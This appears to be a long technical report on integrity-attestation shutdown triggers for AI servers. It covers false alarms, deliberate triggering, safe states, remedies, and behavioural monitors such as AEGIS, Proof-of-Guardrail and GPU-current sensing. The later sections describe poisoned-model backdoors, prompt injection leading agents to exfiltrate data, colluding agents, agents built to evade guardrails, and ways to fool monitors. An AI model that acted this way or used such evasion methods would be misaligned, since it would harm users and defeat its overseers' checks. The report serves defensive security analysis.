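In a data centre with 10,000 servers, checking 300 at random would find tampering about 95% of the time if it affected 1% of the machines. If the operator had tampered with only one server, the chance would be 3%. Random inspection is therefore much better at finding widespread tampering than at finding the theft of a single key, which may be all a forger needs.

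Inspection is also slow. Even if inspectors visited every 30 days and checked every machine, a tampered server would go unnoticed for 15 days on average. A key-erasing enclosure would respond to tampering immediately, if manufacturers adapted one to AI chips.

Physical security doesn't stop attacks carried out without opening the case, so an intact seal on an EPYC Milan server is little evidence that its attestation reports are genuine.

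## What happens when the trigger fires wrongly or is set off on purpose?

The attacks in the previous two sections make an altered machine look healthy. A trigger can also stop a machine that nobody has tampered with, because many harmless changes on a working server alter its measurements.

### Innocent causes of a failed check

Software updates are the best-documented cause of false alarms. Ozga, Le Quoc and Fetzer (2021), in *A practical approach for updating an integrity-enforced operating system*, explain that a verifier with a list of approved hashes cannot distinguish an updated file from a tampered one. Frequent security patches produce so many false alarms that the monitoring becomes unreliable. Google Cloud warns customers that kernel updates and driver installations will make a Shielded VM fail its boot comparison.

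In Spina and colleagues' design, only the platform's vendor can approve a kernel, so a company may be unable to correct such a failure itself. If the company installs an urgent kernel patch before the vendor has approved its hash, the machine fails the integrity check until the vendor approves it.

Repairs to a running kernel can also look like an attack. Invary, which sells kernel checks, acknowledges that well-intentioned software and even kernel updates can violate a kernel's integrity. Linux can patch a running kernel by redirecting calls from a faulty function to a corrected one. It uses a tracing feature that an intruder could also use, so a check for unexpected hooks would flag the patch as well as the intrusion.

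Two machines with identical software can produce different measurements. *PRA-TLS* notes that Linux doesn't always load kernel modules in the same order, and the order affects a TPM register's final value. A verifier can avoid the resulting false alarm by checking each log entry instead of expecting one fixed register value.

Other causes have nothing to do with software changes:

- **Faulty hardware.** A broken GPU may fail to return its report. In a server with eight GPUs, the resulting FAIL also takes the seven healthy ones out of service.
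- **Expired certificates.** If identity certificates last three minutes, as the draft's recommended limit implies at the default interval, a longer outage at the service that issues them would cut off every machine.
- **An unreachable verifier.** A network fault that blocks reports for two minutes would activate the dead man's switch. If the GPU check depends on an online service, an outage there could have the same effect.

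A broken GPU stops one machine, while an expired certificate or a mistake in the baseline can stop every machine that relies on it.

### Evidence on false alarms

Keylime, an open-source system for continuous attestation, collects IMA's log and signed TPM registers from each server and compares the logged files with an approved list. According to Keylime's *Run-time Integrity Monitoring*, a single measured file that is missing from the list puts the server into a failed state. Operators can attach automatic actions to a failure, as Red Hat's *Ensuring system integrity with Keylime* explains, so Keylime can serve as a shutdown trigger.

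*Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019) tested how quickly Keylime reacts by running a script that was not on the approved list. Keylime detected the script in under a second. It can then revoke the keys for the server's network or disk encryption, which isolates the server. But the check responds to unlisted scripts whether or not they are harmful, so an administrator who forgot to list a new backup script could cut off a healthy server just as quickly.

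Ruffin, Wang and colleagues studied Keylime in practice in 2025. According to *PRA-TLS*, which summarises their work, operating-system updates caused false alarms, and the researchers found five ways to evade detection. An operator could therefore suffer repeated false stops and still miss a real intruder. *Toward Usable Open Source Remote Attestation for Cloud and Edge*, a 2025 conference talk by Red Hat engineers Sturmann and Peters, still listed update handling among the gaps that make attestation hard to use.

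*SLEUTH* (2018) had a better result with a different kind of detector, which looks for attacks in a system's audit records. The researchers collected data from four Ubuntu servers for three to five days, during which the servers received four security updates and an upgrade on one server changed 110 packages. The detector raised no alarms about the new files because the researchers had added a rule to trust anything Ubuntu's standard update tools installed. With that rule, the detector would also trust a malicious package that arrived through those tools.

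The test was also short, covering four servers for five days, or 20 server-days. When n trials produce no false alarms, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n at the 95% confidence level. Here that is 0.15 false alarms per server per day, or about one per server per week. SLEUTH and the Keylime tests also covered ordinary servers, so they provide little guidance on how often GPU checks fail.

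### A worked example with invented rates

Even a very low false-alarm rate can cause many stops, because continuous attestation repeats the check so often. In an invented example, a company has 1,000 servers with eight GPUs each, checks every GPU once a minute, and stops a server at the first failure. Each check of a healthy GPU has a one-in-a-million chance of failing.

One server makes 8 × 1,440 = 11,520 GPU checks a day. If failures are independent, its chance of at least one false stop is:

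1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹¹⁵²⁰ ≈ 1.15%

The company should expect about 11.5 false stops a day across its 1,000 servers. Now suppose that real tampering occurs on one server in 100,000 each day and that the check always detects it. That gives 0.01 real stops a day, or one every 100 days. The share of stops that are real is:

0.01 ÷ (11.5 + 0.01) ≈ 0.09%

There are about 1,150 false stops for every real one. At that ratio, an immediate automatic stop is worthwhile only if the harm it prevents in a real case is more than about 1,150 times the harm a false stop causes. That may be true if a spare server can take over within seconds, but it is less likely if each stop disconnects a hospital.

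The company could require two failures in a row on the same GPU. The benefit depends heavily on whether false failures are momentary.

| Rule | False stops per day | Share of stops that are real |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first failure | 11.5 | 0.09% |
| Stop after two in a row, if every false failure is momentary | 0.0000115 | 99.9% |
| Stop after two in a row, if 1% of false failures persist | About 0.115 | 8% |

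In the second row, the company would expect a false stop less than once every 200 years. The third row is more realistic, because a broken GPU or a missing baseline entry will cause another failure when the check is repeated a minute later. A second check filters out false alarms from brief glitches, but not from most of the innocent causes described above.

The weakest assumption in the example is that false stops happen independently. An expired certificate that stopped all 1,000 servers once every 87 days would produce the same average of 11.5 false stops a day. Users would barely notice scattered stops if the company had spare servers, but the expired certificate would take down the whole service at once.

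The results also depend on the invented failure rate. At one false failure per billion checks, nearly half the stops would be real. An operator can measure the rate by running the checks for a while without letting them trigger a shutdown. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the operator would need about three million checks without a false failure, which 1,000 servers would complete in just over six hours. To show that it is below one in a billion, the same servers would need about 260 days.

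### Setting off the trigger deliberately

An attacker who can't alter the chatbot without being detected may still be able to take it offline by making a change that the checks are certain to detect, which triggers a shutdown.

The cloud provider gains little from such an attack, because it can switch the machine off even with a TEE. The trigger matters more when it lets someone stop a service they could not otherwise stop.

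| Attacker | Way to cause a failure | What the trigger adds |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider | Blocking the machine's reports | Almost nothing |
| Someone who can disrupt the network | Blocking reports for two minutes | A brief disruption becomes a lasting outage |
| An employee who can add containers | Starting a harmless container that is not in the baseline | A way to stop the chatbot without permission to do so |
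| An employee who can edit the baseline | Deleting an approved hash | A way to stop every server that uses it |
| An intruder with an ordinary account | Running any unlisted program | A way to stop the server without taking over its kernel |
| A user of an AI agent | Persuading the agent to contact an unlisted address | Possibly a way to stop the server with a prompt |

The last row is an inference from the draft by Spina and colleagues, which compares outgoing connections with a list and treats unlisted data sources as violations. If the operator has set such violations to FAIL and the agent can open web addresses that users supply, a user might stop the server by supplying an unlisted address, without exploiting any bug. A safer design would route the agent's web requests through a separate machine that blocks unlisted addresses. The server would then contact only that machine, so a blocked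 request would not count as a violation.

Physical access provides cruder methods. *PRA-TLS* excludes attackers who remove or reset the TPM, which it classes as a hardware denial of service.

An attacker can also repeat the attack. A replacement server with the same weakness will fail its next check, so the operator has to fix the weakness before restarting the service. After repeated false alarms, staff might switch the trigger off, which would leave the chatbot exposed to a less noticeable attack later.

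### When stopping is dangerous

Cutting off a chatbot usually inconveniences its users. Cutting off a computer that controls machinery or helps with a medical procedure could injure someone.

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with equipment whose controls might fail and cause harm. Its basic international standard, IEC 61508, defines the "safe state" as the state in which the equipment is safe. For an electric heater, that is normally off. Many trains have brakes that close when they lose power, so a failure stops the train. But a ventilator that switches off may kill the patient, and a cooling pump that stops may let a reactor overheat. Such equipment needs a backup that maintains the essential function.

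A shutdown should leave the equipment that the AI controls in a safe state, and turning off the computer may not do that. Suppose an AI model sets the temperature of a chemical process. If its server fails an integrity check and loses power, the heater may stay at the last setting, which an intruder could have chosen. A better design would have a simple, separate controller take over and return the process to a temperature that engineers approved in advance. For a surgical robot, the first step might be to hold the instrument still and hand control to the surgeon.

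Spina and colleagues intend their framework for some industrial systems too, including controllers at the edge of a plant's network. They warn that measuring must not delay time-critical tasks, and suggest matching the interval between checks to the control cycle. This would be impractical for fast machinery, because a control cycle can last milliseconds, whereas a full attestation of Thomas and colleagues' mail filter took more than five seconds. The draft leaves the plant's engineers to decide what a FAIL should do to the equipment.

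Article 14 of the EU AI Act also requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Where appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". The article does not require a system to stop itself when a hash changes, and an automatic trigger would not replace a person's ability to stop the system.

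These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as safety components in electricity and water supply. It will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate, such as medical devices. An ordinary chatbot usually falls into neither group.

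### Remedies and what they cost

Most ways to prevent a false stop either delay a real one or exempt something from the checks, and an intruder can use both.

| Remedy | False stops it prevents | What it gives an intruder |
|---|---|---|
| Alert-only period | Those from unfamiliar but normal behaviour | Freedom to act until enforcement begins |
| Repeated check | Those from momentary faults | Another interval, or a chance to hide the change |
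| Pre-approved updates | Those from planned changes | A reason to attack whoever approves updates |
| Staged restriction | None, but each one does less damage | Continued access to whatever stays on |
| Backup machines | None, but users may not notice them | Little, if the failed machine stops at once |
| Human review | Those a person can explain | The time the review takes |

Alert-only periods are of limited help with updates. In Spina and colleagues' draft, "learn mode" covers only the behavioural checks, so a machine with an unapproved firmware version or container still fails its integrity check.

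Repeating a failed check is more useful when the machine's report is missing than when a genuine report contains the wrong hash. A lost report may well arrive on the second attempt. But if the kernel's hash is wrong, waiting another minute could give an intruder time to restore the original kernel before the second check. The operator could cut off users' traffic after the first failure, then repeat the check before either restoring traffic or shutting the machine down.

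Approving updates in advance addresses the best-documented cause, but Ozga and colleagues explain why it is difficult. Software packages depend on one another, the final configuration can depend on the order of installation, and security patches arrive unpredictably. Packages also contain scripts that change settings as they install, so the result cannot be fully predicted from a list of their files.

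Ozga and colleagues built a proxy that prepares packages before servers install them. It rewrites the packages' scripts to make predictable changes and adds a signature for each file. The verifier can then check signatures instead of keeping a list of every acceptable hash. The proxy handled 99.76% of the packages in the main and community collections of Alpine Linux, a small Linux distribution, and increased their total size by 3.6%. It also compares several copies of the collection, so that a minority of compromised copies cannot supply outdated software or hide an update.

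The drawback is that every server trusts a new signing key, and anyone who stole it could approve malicious software on all of them. The researchers keep the key in an Intel TEE, but the memory-bus attacks described earlier have since weakened that protection against attackers with physical access.

An easier method is to exclude troublesome files. Red Hat's *Configuring Keylime for runtime monitoring* explains how to make Keylime ignore changes to particular files or directories. IMA still measures them, but a change no longer causes a failure. Keylime's demonstration policy for IMA stops it from measuring files on some types of file system, including one that keeps temporary files in memory. An intruder could run a program from there without leaving a measurement. Wang, a researcher at the University of Illinois, told Linux developers that IMA's record may not show everything that has run,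 and listed these two kinds of exclusion as the first reasons.

*What Gets Measured Gets Managed (2025)* describes a system that faces the same trade-off when checking scripts that web pages load from other sites. If its policy blocks a harmless script that has changed, the page may stay broken until an administrator updates the policy, but a policy that allows recent changes may let a malicious script load.

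Restricting the system in stages limits the damage from a false stop. After a first suspicious result, the operator could refuse new conversations and stop agents from sending emails or making payments, while existing users finish reading their answers. This works well for a doubtful behavioural alert, but after a confirmed kernel change it would let an intruder keep reading any data the server still handles.

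Backup machines are the cheapest remedy for scattered failures. If each of the 11.5 false stops in the example took a server offline for an hour, the company would be short about half a server on average, so a few spares would usually be enough. Spares do not help if the same problem stops them too. A company can reduce that risk by updating a few servers first and keeping others on the previous approved version until the new one has passed its checks.

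Human review can catch mistakes that an automatic rule would miss, such as an update somebody forgot to approve. But if the review took 15 minutes and the server kept answering 20 requests per second, an intruder could read 18,000 requests. Reviewers in the example would also see about 1,150 false alarms for every real one, and might stop examining them carefully. Stopping the machine first and reviewing the case before a restart would prevent the intruder from reading requests during the review, but every false alarm would cause an outage.

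An operator could let the system stop individual servers automatically but require human approval for mass stops, for example when more than 5% of servers fail the check within ten minutes. This would prevent an expired certificate from shutting down the whole service, but it would also protect an intruder who had compromised more than 5% of the servers. Failed servers that are still running should therefore at least lose access to sensitive data while someone decides.

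### Who can restart the service

Spina and colleagues recommend replacing a failed machine, which is slower than repairing it. For companies with many machines, they recommend automating recovery, with human checks that depend on how serious the failure was. Operators must document which steps run automatically.

Automatic replacement suits a single broken GPU, since a new server will probably pass. But if an unapproved update caused the failure, every replacement built from the same software will fail too. A sensible rule would be to let the system try one or two replacements and then call a person.

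That person needs authority to change the baseline as well as to turn the machine on or off. Google Cloud requires a specific permission to update a Shielded VM's baseline, and the machine must be running during the update. The update makes the machine's current configuration the new approved state. If an administrator updated the baseline after an unexplained failure just to restore service, they could approve an intruder's kernel. Google Cloud advises customers to update the baseline after planned changes, but to investigate an unexpected failure and be prepared to stop the machine.

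The people under pressure to restore the service should not be able to change the baseline alone. Before approving new measurements, a second person could compare them with a record of planned updates. The company also needs someone on call at night, or a false shutdown at 2 a.m. could last until the office opens.

An outage at the verifier calls for a different kind of override, because replacing machines won't produce a passing result. The operator could let machines that passed their last check keep running for a limited time, such as ten minutes, and record who authorised it. That override should apply only when reports are missing, never when a signed report shows a changed kernel. An intruder who could block the reports would also gain those ten minutes. Users' clients that require a recent result would still refuse to connect.

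## Would the trigger stop an unmodified model that misbehaves?

The trigger would not stop an unmodified model that misbehaves, unless the misbehaviour also changes something the trigger measures. An integrity check shows only that a machine is running the approved software, so a model can do harm while every file, register and kernel table matches the baseline. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests.

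### Harm that leaves the measurements unchanged

Suppose an attacker secretly adds poisoned examples to the chatbot's training data, so that the model recommends a malicious download whenever a user mentions a certain program. The company doesn't notice, approves the model and adds its digest to the baseline. The flawed model then passes every integrity check, and a corrected version would fail until somebody approved it. A model that developed a harmful tendency by accident during training would also pass.

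Harmful instructions can also arrive in the model's input. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that the model reads, and the model follows them because it doesn't reliably separate instructions from data. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an instruction hidden in the header of an astronomy image file. A research agent that opened the file might obey the instruction and send private data to a stranger, even though its weights, program and system prompt were all intact. Spina and colleagues place prompt injection and poisoned training data outside the scope of infrastructure attestation.

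An agent can also misuse a permission it legitimately holds. If the company lets its agent pay suppliers, the agent can pay a fraudulent invoice using valid credentials. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of methods for identifying agents, points out that existing methods establish which agent is connecting but not what it is about to do. Permissions are also often broad. Under the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools and data, logging in to a server gives an agent access to every tool the server offers.

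MITRE describes an industrial version of this problem. A monitor can block connections to equipment that isn't on an approved list, but a command to open the wrong valve may travel over a permitted connection. To catch that command, the monitor would have to parse the equipment's protocol and check the values in each command.

### Attesting an audit or an action

One way to address flawed models is to link a model's hash to evidence about its behaviour. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running a safety benchmark inside a TEE, which then signs a statement linking the model's hash, the audit and the result. Users could then learn how that exact model scored instead of relying on the company's approval. The audit can run only on smaller models, so a developer may first have to compress a larger one by storing its weights less precisely. A separate attestation links the compressed version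 to the original.

The score only covers what the benchmark tests. The poisoned chatbot would probably score well unless one of the questions mentioned the program that sets off its bad advice.

In *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026), an agent keeps a signed record of each action, who authorised it and what happened. Because the agent's own software writes this record, altered software could write a false one. A TPM therefore signs a hash of the recorded outcome together with the machine's register values and a new nonce. A reviewer then judges separately whether somebody authorised the action and whether the machine matched its baseline.

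Sokolov ran a small test using a software TPM, an invented record and a stand-in value for the model. The checking program accepted a good report, detected a changed model measurement, and rejected an old report and a substituted outcome. Every case involved an authorised action, so none covered an approved machine doing something unauthorised.

A hijacked agent could be hard to catch even with a finished version. If the agent had permission to make payments, a fraudulent payment could appear in the record as an authorised action on an approved machine. The record would still help an investigator, but only after the money had gone.

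### Limits derived from an agent's job

Li and colleagues built AEGIS to check what an agent does while it runs on a shared research computer. On these computers, an agent inherits all the permissions of the scientist who starts it. If the scientist has three projects, the agent can access the data of all three, even if its task concerns only one. AEGIS sets narrower limits for each job and treats anything outside them as a violation.

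The limits specify which files the agent may use, which network addresses it may contact, how much data it may send, which tools it may run and whether it may share data with other agents. Users can write the limits themselves, start from a template for a common type of job, or have a language model infer them from a description of the task. Li and colleagues advise human review where security matters most, because AEGIS won't detect a harmful action that the limits allow.

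The system works as follows:

1. AEGIS signs the limits and ties them to the job's number in Slurm, the program that schedules work on the computers. This prevents an attacker from substituting looser limits.
2. A monitoring program in each machine's kernel records the files the agent opens, the data it reads and writes, its network connections and the programs it starts.
3. Every second, AEGIS signs a bundle of evidence that contains the access log, the data totals and a hash of the state of the agent's process.
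4. A central verifier compares the evidence with the limits. It also looks for files that one agent writes and another soon reads, which may mean that two agents are working together to leak data.
5. Depending on how serious a violation is, AEGIS can slow the job, remove its access to files, suspend it, or end it and revoke its credentials.

Li and colleagues tested four attacks. The malicious instructions came from a shared data file, a temporary folder that another user's job could write to, or a compromised tool, or through several agents acting together. On a real server, AEGIS detected each attack in all three trials, with a median delay of about half a second. The delay mostly reflects the test design, since the researchers launched each attack halfway through a one-second interval. Before detection, the agents had typically sent between 50 and 519 bytes, which is very little data,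 although a password would fit in 50 bytes.

The researchers also replayed the attacks in a controlled setting to see which parts of AEGIS mattered.

| System | Attacks detected, out of four |
|---|---|
| AEGIS with every check | 4 |
| AEGIS without its list of known injection patterns | 3 |
| AEGIS checking only file paths | 0 |
| Network monitoring for data leaks | 2 |
| File auditing | 2 |
| A strict sandbox | 2 |
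| Analysis of each agent separately | 0 |

The list of known injection patterns is off by default, so the second row may better represent an ordinary installation. Four attacks are also too few to estimate a detection rate for attacks the researchers didn't think of.

AEGIS raised no false alarms during 42 harmless actions in six workflows. By the 3/n rule from the previous section, the true rate could still be as high as:

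3 ÷ 42 ≈ 7% of actions

At that rate, an agent that performed 1,000 harmless actions a day would cause about 70 false alarms. The real figure may be far lower, but showing that would take many more trials.

AEGIS is useful against a hijacked agent that strays outside its job, but it has no rule against harm done within the job's limits. For example, an agent that needs to read genetic data and contact a language-model provider could leak some of the data in its prompts, as long as it stayed within its data allowance.

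AEGIS also relies on an uncompromised kernel and doesn't use a TEE or TPM. The intruder in the opening example could give it false evidence, so an operator would still need the kernel checks described earlier.

### Proof that a safety filter ran

Many AI services use a guardrail, a program that screens a model's inputs, answers or use of tools. Hashing the guardrail's files can show that nobody has altered them, but not that the service used the guardrail for a particular answer. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, describe a way for users to check this:

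1. The developer puts an open-source guardrail inside a TEE, together with a program that passes the agent's inputs and answers through it. The TEE measures both.
2. The developer then loads the agent. The TEE doesn't measure this part, so the developer can keep the agent's design secret.
3. When a user asks a question, the program produces an answer under the guardrail and hashes the question and answer together.
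4. The TEE signs a report containing this hash and the measurement of the guardrail code.
5. The user checks the signature, compares the measurement with the published code, and recalculates the hash.

Jin and colleagues tested the check with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's TEE. The check detected altered guardrail code in all 10 trials, altered reports in all 100 trials, and altered answers in all 100 trials. Generating an answer took 25% to 38% longer than without the TEE, and producing the signed report added about a tenth of a second. The server cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as a small ordinary server that could run the agent, mainly because the TEE needs far more memory.

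An answer with a valid proof can still be unsafe, because guardrails make mistakes. In the tests, Llama Guard 3, a widely used content filter, caught 54% of unsafe material, and 41% of what it flagged was safe. Users would still have received a valid proof for the unsafe material it missed.

A dishonest developer could also study the open-source guardrail and design an agent to get around it. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that presents a valid proof alongside false advice. If the agent could run commands inside the TEE, it might bypass the guardrail altogether. They suggest letting the developer supply only text prompts that can't run as code.

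Two details of the experiments weaken the proof further. Llama Guard 3 ran on an outside service, so the signed report covered the code that contacted the service but not the filter's weights. In a demonstration on the messaging app Telegram, the hash covered only the answer, so the proof didn't show which question the agent was answering.

### Watching a GPU's electrical current

AEGIS and Proof-of-Guardrail both depend on software or hardware that the machine's owner might attack. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a sensor that the owner doesn't control. Its proposed use is to check compliance with an agreement that lets a data centre answer users' requests but not train new models. The operator declares what each GPU is doing, and an outside inspector compares the GPU's electrical current with recordings of the declared work.

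Kimpson clamped a sensor to the power supply of one NVIDIA H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. The monitoring software learned the patterns of three declared activities: idling, reading prompts and generating text. It then scored each five-second stretch of new current for how unusual it looked. A stretch counted as unusual if it scored higher than 95% of the stretches in a separate recording of declared work. An alarm required three unusual stretches out of five in a row.

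During a day of test recordings, the monitor detected all 188 periods of training that Kimpson had hidden between periods of text generation, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was idle for almost all of that time. The GPU generated text for less than half an hour, without a false alarm. That is too short to rule out a rate as high as about six false alarms an hour, so the rate for a busy chatbot is still largely unknown.

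The monitor also depends on complete reference recordings. When Kimpson used only recordings of text generation, the monitor sounded an alarm during 99.97% of the GPU's idle time. Kimpson calls this a loud failure, because an inspector can tell from the constant alarms that something is wrong.

A different omission made the monitor miss all 188 hidden periods. Kimpson left idling out of the patterns the software learned but kept it in the recording that set the threshold. The software then scored idling as so unusual that the threshold rose above the scores for training. The monitor also raised no alarm on the declared work, so an inspector would have had no sign of the problem.

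A dishonest operator could produce a similar result by secretly training a model while the inspector records the threshold. The recording had 340 stretches of declared work. Adding 18 stretches of training brought the share of training to:

18 ÷ (340 + 18) ≈ 5.03%

The threshold is the score that 5% of stretches exceed, so this was just enough to raise it to the level of training. The monitor then missed the hidden training that most resembled declared work but still flagged over 99% of the ordinary training. An inspector who tested it only with ordinary training would conclude that it worked. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the reference recordings and test the monitor with training that closely resembles the declared work.

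All of this evidence comes from one GPU and a model with 168 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The method can detect that a GPU is training a model when it should be answering questions, which is a different kind of misbehaviour from a chatbot giving harmful answers. Writing a scam email probably draws much the same current as writing a recipe, though Kimpson didn't test this.

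### Exact baselines and judgements about what is normal

Two verifiers using the same approved hash will always agree on whether a file matches it. However, the result shows only whether the file has changed, not how the model behaves. Behavioural checks cover more, but somebody has to decide what counts as normal behaviour.

With AEGIS, somebody makes that decision when writing the limits. Comparing an action with them is then almost as mechanical as comparing hashes. TERMon, which watches an image-recognition model's outputs, and Kimpson's monitor learn what is normal from examples, so their results depend on which examples they receive. Normal behaviour can also change over time. Using a reference built from about four minutes of text generation, Kimpson's monitor flagged 29% of the text generation recorded on other days. If every flag stopped a server, the operator would face the problems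 with false alarms described in the previous section.

Proof-of-Guardrail combines the two kinds of check. It proves exactly which guardrail ran, but the guardrail's own judgement about the answer can be wrong.

| Check | What it compares against | Harm it can miss | Connection to a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| File and boot hashes | Approved hashes | Anything approved software can do | Available in existing cloud products |
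| AEGIS | Limits for one job | Harm within those limits | Automatic, but without published test results for the stop |
| Proof-of-Guardrail | The published guardrail code | Whatever the guardrail misses | None, because the user checks the proof |
| Supply current | Recordings of declared work | Harmful answers | None, because inspectors investigate |

Of these three behavioural systems, only AEGIS is connected to an automatic stop. Li and colleagues wrote the software that instructs Slurm to suspend or end a job, but they report only how quickly AEGIS detected the attacks, not how quickly or reliably it stopped them. Of the behavioural triggers described earlier, the one Spina and colleagues propose exists only in their draft, and OpenAI's relies on staff to pause the activity.

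An operator could use integrity checks to protect a behavioural monitor. The baseline would include the monitor's program and the agent's limits, and the kernel checks would look for an intruder trying to falsify the monitor's evidence. If any of these measurements changed, the operator could stop the machine at once, because the monitor's reports would no longer be reliable. If the monitor reported a doubtful action, the operator would do better to first suspend the agent until someone had reviewed the action, rather than end its job.
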